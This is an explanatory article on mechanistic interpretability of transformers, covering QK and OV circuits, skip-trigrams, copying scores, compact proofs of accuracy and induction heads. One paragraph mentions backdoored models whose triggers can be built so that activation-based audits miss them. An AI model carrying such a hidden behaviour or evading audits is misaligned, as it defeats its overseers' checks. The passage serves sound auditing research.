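# Why input-dependent attention patterns limit weight-based analysis of transformers

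## What is inside a transformer, and what would it mean to read its weights?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every text. Each time the network runs, it computes a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations.

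Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer networks such as transformers, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled program. One approach is static weight reading, which means inferring what a network does from its parameters alone, without running it on inputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took this approach a long way with very small transformers built only from attention layers, the layers that move information between positions in a text. In full-size language models, static weight reading explains only part of what the network does. Much of the difficulty comes from attention, because which earlier words a layer draws on depends on the text as well as the weights.

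### From text to logits

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries. The embedding matrix W_E has one column per vocabulary entry. The model first looks up the column for each token in the text, which gives one vector per position. The length of each vector, d_model, ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

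That vector is the starting state of the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into logits, one number per vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Since the stream is a running sum and W_U is linear, the logits are also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each component that added to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the full decomposition in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

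Between W_E and W_U, attention layers alternate with MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"). GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 96 layers of this alternating kind. An MLP layer works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = W_out g(W_in x)

Here g is a simple non-linear function applied to each entry of the vector separately, such as one that sets negative entries to zero. The entries of its output are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions.

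Most models also normalize the vector before each layer. They subtract its mean, divide by its standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and offset to each entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into the next weight matrix. The division multiplies the vector by a number that depends on the input. The formulas below, like theirs, leave out normalization and constant (bias) terms.

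### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same answer and shows that each head adds its own output to the stream, so it is enough to follow a single head.

Take a query position, the place where the head will write its output, and a source position, a place it might draw information from. The head multiplies the vector x_q at the query position by a matrix W_Q to get a "query", and the vector x_k at the source position by W_K to get a "key". The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d_head, is the attention score:

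score = (W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k) / √d_head = x_q^T W_QK x_k / √d_head, where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

For each query position, the head computes a score for every permitted source, which is the query position itself or any position before it, because a model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. A softmax then turns these scores into weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights for all query positions together form the attention pattern A, where A_ij is the weight that query position i gives to source position j.

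What remains is to move the information. The head multiplies each source vector by W_V, averages the results using the weights in the pattern, and multiplies the average by W_O to bring it back to the width of the residual stream. In one line:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The QK matrix thus determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes when it attends there. The two operations are linked only through A.

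| Symbol | Shape | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x_i | d_model | residual stream vector at position i, as a column |
| W_E | d_model × vocabulary | embedding |
| W_U | vocabulary × d_model | unembedding |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | query, key and value matrices of one head |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | output matrix of one head |
| W_QK = W_Q^T W_K | d_model × d_model | QK matrix: two residual vectors in, one score out |
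| W_OV = W_O W_V | d_model × d_model | OV matrix: attended vector in, written vector out |
| A_ij | one number | attention weight from query position i to source position j |

These formulas don't depend on a token's position, so the model needs another way to represent word order. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, which leaves the formulas unchanged. Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. This inserts a rotation between W_Q^T and W_K that depends on the distance between the two tokens, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes. Such a head has a different QK matrix for every distance, so a single W_QK is a simplification. The OV matrix is unchanged.

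### Why the products matter and the separate matrices do not

It is tempting to open a trained model and start looking at W_Q. The trouble is that W_Q has no meaning apart from W_K. Double every entry of W_Q and halve every entry of W_K, and the head computes exactly the same scores. More generally, take any invertible matrix M of size d_head × d_head, replace W_Q by M W_Q and W_K by (M^T)^-1 W_K, and multiply out:

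(M W_Q)^T (M^T)^-1 W_K = W_Q^T M^T (M^T)^-1 W_K = W_Q^T W_K

M cancels out. Similarly, multiplying W_V by an invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse leaves W_OV unchanged. Infinitely many sets of Q, K, V and O matrices therefore describe the same head, and which set a training run produces is partly accidental.

To match heads between two trained models, Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, compared the QK and OV products because these don't have this ambiguity, unlike the raw matrices. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) warns that rescaling W_Q against W_K changes the size of the gradients (how strongly the model's error responds to each weight), so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the model's function stays the same. RoPE rules out many choices of M on the query-key side but still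 allows this simple rescaling.

The products are large but have low rank. In a model with 12 heads of width 64, like most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, d_model is 768, so each W_QK has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64. The head's scores therefore depend on at most 64 independent directions of the 768 on the query side, and likewise on the key side.

### Why a raw weight means nothing by itself

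Using the products removes one ambiguity, but the meaning of their individual entries remains unclear. For example, the entry in row 3, column 7 of W_QK links coordinate 3 of the query-side vector to coordinate 7 of the source-side vector. This would be informative if each coordinate had a meaning, but the architecture gives no reason to expect that.

Suppose we rotate the whole residual stream by an orthogonal matrix R, so that every vector x becomes Rx. We then multiply R into every matrix that writes to the stream, and its inverse R^T into every matrix that reads from it. Each layer undoes the rotation on the way in and restores it on the way out, so the model's output does not change. But W_QK becomes R W_QK R^T, and each of its entries is now a mixture of the old ones. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models in 4-bit arithmetic, relies on this freedom to rotate the stream.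 The residual stream therefore has no privileged basis, meaning that no set of axes is special.

The mean-subtraction step in normalization is a small exception because it singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Li and Shen describe how to remove this exception by folding the step into the neighbouring weights, after which any rotation is allowed.

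Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a model of about 200 million parameters, which they had trained with a normalization that treats all axes alike. Its test loss (the average prediction error) was about 3.02 before rotation, and random rotations changed it by less than retraining from a different random start would. But in an ordinary trained model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if training treated all axes alike. They provisionally suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. These coordinates may have a function, since *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found that they generally work as a specialized module for predicting common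 tokens. The lack of preferred axes therefore describes what the architecture can compute, and is only roughly true of the coordinates in a trained model. Most individual entries of W_QK and W_OV still have no meaning of their own.

The way out is to multiply until the axes do mean something. Tokens are the obvious choice. Under the rotation W_E becomes R W_E and W_U becomes W_U R^T, so that in the product W_U W_OV W_E every R meets an R^T and cancels. Each entry of this product relates one vocabulary item to another, whatever coordinates the model happens to use inside. W_E^T W_QK W_E has the same property. Multiplied out like this, the two matrices are the head's OV circuit and QK circuit. (Researchers who studied convolutional image models had already found that raw weights need this kind of context.)

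Neurons are another candidate for meaningful axes. The function g acts on each entry separately, so rotating its input is not equivalent to rotating its output. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes individual neurons more likely to represent something meaningful. But many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a property of the input, such as being part of a French sentence. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Dimensions are scarce. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons in the first half of a 50-layer model as there are dimensions in the residual stream. Researchers train an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder,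 to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, hoping that those directions are the features. One can multiply weights out to these directions just as one can to tokens. But the dictionary is learned from activations on a body of text, so an analysis that uses it is no longer purely static.

### Weights, activations and interventions

Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head copies names. Using only the weights, they could compute W_U W_OV W_E and check whether attending to a name raises that name's logit. They could also run the model on sentences containing names and record where the head attends, which is evidence from activations and shows what the head did on those sentences. Neither check establishes that the model's answer depended on the head. To test that, researchers intervene by replacing a component's output and measuring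 how much the model's predictions change. In ablation, they replace the output with zero or with its average over many texts. In activation patching, they replace the output on one text with the same component's output on another.

Recording and intervening both require choosing inputs, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token texts. The weights don't change with the input, so a conclusion that followed from the weights alone would hold for every input, including those nobody thought to test.

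Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, make this case with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the text. An auditor who studies activations may miss a backdoor unless the test inputs happen to include its trigger, and some backdoors can be built cryptographically so that no efficient search will find the trigger. Their own weight reader, a language model that answers questions about another network's parameters, has so far worked only on transformers of about 2,000 parameters, so it illustrates the aim but is only weak evidence that the aim is achievable. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give a reason for reading weights that doesn't depend on backdoors. They argue that an explanation fitted to activations makes it hard to predict how the network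 will behave on text unlike the text studied, or to know which parameters to edit to change its behaviour.

In a small case from *Circuit Insights* (2025), the weights alone were only partly informative. The study traced which features influenced one another on the prompt "The team completed all" and compared the result with the connections visible in the weights. One connection from a feature in the lowest layer appeared in both. Other traced connections depended on the words before "all", as one would expect. For one feature in layer 20, the tokens with the strongest weight connections were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which had nothing to do with its behaviour. It became active when it received strong input from an earlier feature, whose top tokens were more sensible ("All", "all" and "ALL").

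In the formula for a single head, W_QK and W_OV are fixed, and anyone with the model file can compute them. But the vectors x_j and the pattern A depend on the input text, and above the first layer the vectors also include whatever earlier heads and MLP layers have added. This raises the question of how much of a transformer's behavior one can work out from its weights before choosing an input.

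## What can be read from the weights of a one-layer attention-only transformer?

The simplest transformer has no layers. It embeds the current token and then unembeds it, so its logits for the next token are one column of the matrix W_U W_E. It has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. Elhage and colleagues point out that the same product appears in every larger transformer, because the residual stream also carries the embedding directly to the unembedding. There it often supplies pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

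A model with one attention layer between the embedding and the unembedding can also use earlier tokens. If it has no MLP layers, its weights still multiply out to tables that relate tokens to tokens, which anyone can read without running the model.

### From layers to paths

Let t_i be the one-hot vector for the token at position i, which is all zeros except for a 1 in that token's place. Its embedding is then W_E t_i. Each head h adds its output to the residual stream, and W_U converts the total into logits:

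logits at i = W_U (W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h W_E t_j)

Multiplying out the bracket gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

This step, called path expansion, turns a product of layers into a sum with one term for each route from the input tokens to the output. The term W_U W_E is the direct path, the same bigram table as in the model with no layers. Every other term is a route through one head h, which carries information about the token at position j to position i with weight A^h_ij and changes the logits there.

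The attention weights also start from tokens. Before the softmax, the score that head h gives to the pair (i, j) is

score = t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK^h W_E) t_j / √d_head

The bracketed products in the last two formulas are the head's OV and QK circuits, so each head can be described by two tables. A QK entry gives the score for attending from one token to an earlier one, and an OV entry gives how much attending fully to one token changes another token's logit. The softmax that produces A^h is the only part of the formula that isn't a fixed table.

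Normalization is only a small complication. In the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the vector that enters the attention layer is a token's embedding, so one can normalize every column of W_E in advance. Normalizing before the unembedding multiplies all the logits at a position by the same positive number, which changes the model's confidence but not the ranking of its predictions. Word order is a bigger complication because these models add position vectors when they compute queries and keys. This doesn't affect the OV circuit, but it adds terms to the attention scores that the QK circuit over tokens leaves out. A few heads attend mainly by position, for instance to the current or the previous token, and the QK circuit over tokens explains little of their behavior.

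With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads has 24 of these tables, plus one for the direct path, for a total of more than 60 billion entries. The entries can't vary independently, however. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) explains that the rank of the direct path is at most d_model, and that the QK and OV circuits keep the low rank of the head's own matrices. For a head of width 64, each table is the product of two thin matrices with a total of 6.4 million entries.

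### Reading skip-trigrams

In a head's QK circuit, the column for a word such as "keep" holds a score for every possible current token. If the score for "in" is high, the head tends to look back from "in" to an earlier "keep". The "keep" column of the OV circuit holds the effect of attending to "keep" on every possible next token. If the entry for "mind" is large, attending to "keep" makes "mind" more likely. Together the two entries encode the pattern "keep … in mind", which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, meaning three tokens with a gap of any length after the first.

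"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" searched the tables of several one-layer models for large entries and found that most heads devote much of their capacity to copying. The OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and the QK circuit attends back only from places where that token could plausibly come next. For example, if "lambda" appeared earlier and the current token is a backslash, a head raises the logit of "lambda", which completes the command for the Greek letter in the typesetting language LaTeX. Some copying heads handle quirks of the tokenizer. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space comes before it but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, so certain heads attend from "R" to the whole name and predict "alph". Other skip-trigrams store facts. If "Israel" appeared earlier, a later "K" raises the logit of "nes", the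 next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

Adding the same number to every score for one current token leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a QK entry is large or small only relative to others in its row, and there is no obviously right way to compare rows. An OV or QK entry may be close to zero only because another head already produces the same effect. Since the attention weights over source tokens sum to one, the effect of a skip-trigram depends on what else is in the text.

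The two-table form also forces a head into certain mistakes. Once the source token is fixed, a head's effect on a next token is the product of two numbers, the attention from the current token and the OV entry for the next one. Suppose a head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and that attending fully to "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay". The head then makes these changes:

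| Current token | Change to "mind" | Change to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| "at" | +1.6 | +1.2 |

The one-layer model has learned "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it can't avoid also promoting "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" appears in the text.

Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the expanded weights, and described them as an early case of using interpretability to explain a model's failures. To someone who saw only the outputs, a model that favours "keep at mind" would just look strange. Elhage and colleagues didn't measure how much these errors reduced prediction accuracy, though, and other heads may cancel some of them.

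### A test for copying

Nobody can read billions of entries, so a number that summarizes what a table does would help. Copying is a good behavior to summarize this way because it maps something to itself, and eigenvalues describe when a matrix does that. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv.

Suppose v is an eigenvector of a head's OV circuit M, with eigenvalue λ, and treat v as a weighted mixture of tokens. If λ is a positive real number, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture, in the same proportions. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries, so in practice it describes two groups of tokens, perhaps singular and plural words. Attending to a token in one group then raises the logits of that group and lowers those of the other.

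A matrix with random entries shows no such preference. If every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the matrix is called a Ginibre matrix, and its eigenvalues are distributed symmetrically around zero, with many of them complex. This theory doesn't strictly apply to OV circuits, which are products of several matrices, but Elhage and colleagues found a similar distribution in a model with random initial weights. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the tables by eye.

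The calculation takes little compute despite the size of the tables, because AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues for any two matrices A and B of suitable shapes. The 50,000 × 50,000 matrix (W_U W_O)(W_V W_E) therefore has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 64 × 64 matrix (W_V W_E)(W_U W_O). A common score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, Σλ / Σ|λ|. It is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 when all are negative, and close to 0 for a large random matrix.

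A high score is good evidence of copying but doesn't prove it. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals its trace, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. In an OV circuit each diagonal entry is the effect of attending to a token on that same token's logit. A positive sum of eigenvalues therefore guarantees that tokens raise their own logits on average, and says nothing definite about any single token. Take a vocabulary of just two tokens and the OV circuit

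M = [[−1, −3], [2, 4]]

where columns stand for the attended token and rows for the affected logit. The trace is −1 + 4 = 3 and the determinant is (−1)(4) − (−3)(2) = 2. The eigenvalues therefore satisfy λ² − 3λ + 2 = 0, which gives λ = 1 and λ = 2. Both are positive, so the copying score takes its maximum value of 1. Yet attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2.

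This can happen because the eigenvectors, (3, −2) for λ = 1 and (1, −1) for λ = 2, are only about 11 degrees apart. The first token, (1, 0), equals (3, −2) minus twice (1, −1), a difference of two larger vectors that mostly cancel. Multiplying by M leaves (3, −2) unchanged and doubles the part being subtracted, which makes the first coordinate negative. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, positive eigenvalues would rule out a negative diagonal entry, but nothing in a transformer makes them perpendicular.

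Elhage and colleagues knew of this kind of case and also considered other measures, such as the diagonal itself, or how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These heads appeared to copy by all the measures, but the researchers didn't think any of them completely defined copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than individual tokens, which helps with pronouns and verb forms.

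The score can also hide structure when eigenvalues cancel. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models on a symbolic version of the IOI task. The input is two names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model has to produce the other. A model with one layer and two heads got all 60 possible sequences right. The QK circuit of one head had eigenvalues of about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i, which gives a score of −0.06, about what one would expect from a random matrix. But the head always attended to the first two names. It still did so when Adhikari replaced every name's embedding with the same average, so it must have been using position, which the QK circuit over tokens leaves out.

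### From a reading to a guarantee

A summary statistic can't show how much of a model's behaviour an interpretation covers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) sets a much stricter test by using an interpretation of the weights to prove a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs.

Researchers trained 151 one-layer, one-head, attention-only transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The vocabulary was those 64 numbers, and the residual stream had 32 dimensions. On average, the models chose the right number on 99.92% of sequences.

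The tables suggested that the model attends most to the largest number and outputs whatever it attends to. In the QK circuit, the score depended almost entirely on the number the head was looking back at and hardly at all on the number it was looking from. In a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces in order of size, the first piece was about 620 times larger than the second. The score rose by about 1.24 on average each time the source number went up by one, and because the softmax exponentiates scores, the attention weight rose by a factor of about 3.4. In the OV circuit, attending to a number from about 7 upwards raised that number's own logit more than any other, and the circuit's diagonal entries were about 22 higher than the rest on average. The direct path and the position-dependent terms were small.

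Under this account, the largest token still wins only narrowly on some sequences. If a sequence contains 50 once and 49 once, with nothing else near them, the average figures put about 77% of the attention on 50, which wins by roughly 12 logits. If 49 appears three times, 50 gets only 53% of the attention and its lead shrinks to about 1.5. Entries in the direct path are typically about 2.5 in size, so they could reverse the result. A proof has to cover such sequences, which the description "attend to the largest and copy it" leaves out.

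Each proof in the study combines a calculation on the weights with a mathematical argument that the result can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The calculation must use the worst possible value for anything the interpretation doesn't explain, which is far harsher than an ordinary ablation. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

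The longest proof uses no interpretation and simply runs the model on all 64^4 sequences, almost 17 million. A much shorter one uses the split into a direct path, a QK circuit and an OV circuit. It depends on a property of the softmax that takes only a little algebra to see. Fix the largest number in the sequence and the last number, and pick a wrong answer. Let d_j be the amount by which attending to position j favours the wrong answer over the right one, and let c be the same quantity for the direct path. The model prefers the wrong answer when

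Σ_j A_j d_j + c > 0

Each A_j equals e^(s_j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, where s_j is the attention score. Multiplying through by that sum, which is positive, gives the equivalent condition

Σ_j e^(s_j) (d_j + c) > 0

Leaving position aside, each term now depends only on the number at its own position. Among the numbers other than the largest and the last, one contributes the largest term, and replacing the rest of them with it can't lower the sum. If the model still gets this simplified sequence right, and the same holds for every wrong answer, it must get the original right too. So it is enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and most of the arithmetic becomes lookups in precomputed tables.

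Even shorter proofs rely on the interpretation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Because attention grows steadily with the size of the source number, a proof can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case among them. It can also assume the worst direct-path effect over all possible last numbers instead of checking each one separately. However, the estimate may then combine two worst cases that can't occur together. One remedy, when two quantities depend on the same number, is to move the average of one into the other before taking the two minimums. Without this step, the guarantee for the basic proof of this type fell from 70% to 35%.

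The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. These are the averages for some of them over the 151 models:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Split into three paths, at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also approximate the QK circuit by its largest piece | 67.5% | 4 million |
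| Approximate both the QK circuit and the direct path | 61.0% | 2 million |

Splitting the model into paths cut the work by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Further approximations saved much less work and lowered the guarantee much more. At this model size, the last three proofs in the table take similar amounts of work, and the approximations would be worthwhile only in larger models. Still, a guarantee of 60 to 70% is far above the 1.6% expected from random guessing, and it covers every input.

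Testing every input becomes infeasible as sequences get longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, it would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The proof that splits the model into paths took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

The gap between 70% and 99.9% comes partly from combining worst cases and partly from real behaviour that the interpretation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for the second cause. When a proof approximated the QK circuit by its largest piece, the bound tended to be better for models in which that piece was more dominant, so a more accurate description gave a better bound for a proof of the same length. They found no good shortcut for the OV circuit and had to multiply out the whole table to bound its behaviour.

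They also approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, and each approximation left a small error with no visible structure. In the actual model, these errors mostly did not add up. But a proof can't rely on that without an explanation for it, so it has to assume the errors combine in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. This happened inside a single head, and the problem seems likely to get worse with size because a deep network has many more places where errors could compound.

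Later work has used the method mostly to grade explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared rival accounts of small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, and its new account gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier ones. Progress on larger models has been slower, partly because each model and task has needed its own handwritten proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations at many layers from one set of features. This approach gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but for a complete language model of 33 million parameters the error terms were too large to guarantee anything. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment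 Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", though it sees the compact proofs as a useful step towards other kinds of explanation.

### Do researchers fully understand one-layer models?

Elhage and colleagues asked whether they had fully understood their one-layer models, and answered that it depends on what "fully understood" means. They compared their understanding to how one understands a giant linear regression from looking at its weights, or a large database from knowing how a query works. In their view, no mystery remains about the algorithm, and every parameter has a meaning in terms of tokens. But the tables are far too large for anyone to hold in their head, and better summaries would require further work. They also thought the result shouldn't be very surprising, because an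 ordinary one-layer neural network is a generalized linear model and a single attention layer, they wrote, is "mostly" one too.

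## How do weights show that attention heads in two layers work together?

In a one-layer model every head reads token embeddings. A head in a second layer reads the residual stream after the first layer has added to it, so its input at position i is

x_i = W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_ik W_OV^h W_E t_k

where the sum runs over the first-layer heads. This need not make any difference. A head of width 64 reads from and writes to a small part of a 768-dimensional stream, and a second-layer head that reads none of the directions the first layer writes to will respond only to the embeddings. If that were true of every head, Elhage and colleagues point out, a two-layer model would just be a one-layer model with more heads. When the directions do overlap, the heads are said to compose. Both sets of directions are in the weights, so one can look for composition without running the model.

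### Three kinds of composition

The later head reads the residual stream through three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. In Q-composition, an earlier head's output changes the later head's queries; in K-composition, it changes the keys; and in V-composition, it changes the values.

V-composition is the easiest to work out. Call the earlier head h1 and the later one h2. The later head's output at position i is Σ_j A^h2_ij W_OV^h2 x_j, and the part of x_j that came from h1 is Σ_k A^h1_jk W_OV^h1 W_E t_k. Substituting one into the other and collecting terms gives

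Σ_k (A^h2 A^h1)_ik (W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1) W_E t_k

This has the same form as the output of a single head. Its attention pattern is A^h2 A^h1, in which the weights for each query position still sum to one, and its OV matrix is W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, if h1 and h2 both attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. They often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and suggested that virtual heads may already do this. In the two-layer model they studied most closely, though, an ablation showed that virtual heads added little to the predictions.

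Q- and K-composition don't simplify in this way. Write u_i for the embedding at position i and v_i for the average of the embeddings that h1 attends to from there, so that x_i = u_i + W_OV^h1 v_i if we ignore the other first-layer heads. Leaving out the division by √d_head, the later head's attention score for query position i and source position j is then a sum of four terms:

| Term | What it compares |
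|---|---|
| u_i^T W_QK^h2 u_j | the two tokens themselves, as in a one-layer model |
| v_i^T (W_OV^h1)^T W_QK^h2 u_j | what h1 brought to the query position with the source token (Q-composition) |
| u_i^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 v_j | the query token with what h1 brought to the source position (K-composition) |
| v_i^T (W_OV^h1)^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 v_j | what h1 brought to each position (both) |

In the K-composition term, the attention that position j receives depends on tokens before j. A head that reads only embeddings can't do this, because its score for a pair of positions depends only on the two tokens and their positions. K-composition therefore changes where a head attends, giving it a kind of attention pattern that no first-layer head could have. V-composition only moves information twice, so it can be rewritten as one more head.

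### The composition score

Each kind of composition has its own matrix product. If W_OV^h1 writes only to directions that W_QK^h2 ignores on the key side, then W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 is zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore measured the size of each product by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and divided by the norms of the two matrices:

| Composition | Score |
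|---|---|
| Q | ‖(W_QK^h2)^T W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖) |
| K | ‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖) |
| V | ‖W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_OV^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖) |

The score lies between 0 and 1. Doubling one head's weights doesn't change it, and neither does rotating the whole residual stream. Two unrelated heads still score above zero because random directions overlap a little. If the directions are completely random, the squared score averages 1/d_model, so the typical score is about 0.036 for a stream of 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimated this chance overlap from random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it.

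A toy case with three dimensions shows what the score picks up. Let e1, e2 and e3 be the unit vectors along the axes. The earlier head has W_OV = e3 e1^T, so it reads coordinate 1 and writes to coordinate 3. The later head has W_QK = e1 e3^T, so its attention score is coordinate 1 of the query-side vector times coordinate 3 of the source-side vector. The two products are

W_QK W_OV = e1 (e3^T e3) e1^T = e1 e1^T

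W_QK^T W_OV = e3 (e1^T e3) e1^T = 0

All the norms involved are 1 except that of the second product, so the K-composition score is 1 and the Q-composition score is 0.

Suppose the text is "A B A", A has the embedding e1, B has the embedding e2, and the earlier head always attends to the previous token. At position 2 it reads A and adds e3 to the stream. At position 3 it reads B, whose coordinate 1 is zero, and adds nothing. The later head's scores from the second A are 0 for position 1, 1 for position 2 and 0 for position 3, so it attends mostly to B, the token that followed the first A. The product e1 e1^T matches the second A with the first, but because the earlier head moved the information about the first A one position forward, the match directs the later head's attention to B.

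The toy heads can score close to 1 because each uses a single direction, but real heads can't. If the same construction handled 64 tokens in 64 separate directions, each matrix and the product would have norm 8. Two heads of width 64 could therefore overlap perfectly, with every direction equally strong, and still score only 8/(8 × 8) = 0.125.

A higher score than this requires a few directions to dominate. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue that this is a weakness of the measure, because the strongest directions can hide how much the rest overlap. They computed K-composition scores for a publicly available two-layer attention-only model with two previous-token heads in its first layer. Both heads should have been linked to the model's strongest induction head, but only one had a large score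 with it, and many unrelated pairs of heads scored well above zero. An alternative measure that counts all directions equally was large for both expected pairs and small for the others. A low composition score is therefore weak evidence that two heads don't interact.

The score also doesn't show what information the earlier head passes on. Suppose the later head in the toy case instead has W_QK = e2 e3^T. The K-composition score is still 1, but the product is now e2 e1^T, so the head attends from B to positions just after A. With W_QK = −e1 e3^T, the score is again 1, but the head avoids the positions it attended to in the original version. The product's eigenvalues distinguish the three versions, since its only non-zero eigenvalue is 1 in the original and −1 in the third, while the second has none.

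### How an induction head works

In small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues found that composition mostly served to form what they named induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

The tokenizer splits "Dursley", a family name from the Harry Potter books, into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the name has already appeared once in a text, and the model is now processing the second "urs".

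A previous-token head in the first layer attends from every position to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token to the residual stream. At the first "ley", the residual stream therefore records that the previous token was "urs". The second-layer head uses this record to compute its key, which is called K-composition. Its keys are in effect shifted by one position, so the key at "ley" represents "urs". The query at the second "urs" is computed from the current token and matches that key. The head then attends to "ley", and its OV circuit copies that token, which raises the logit of "ley". When the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

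Copying heads in a one-layer model have to rely on general statistics about which tokens plausibly follow which. An induction head instead uses what came after the current token earlier in the text, so it works even for names that never appeared in training.

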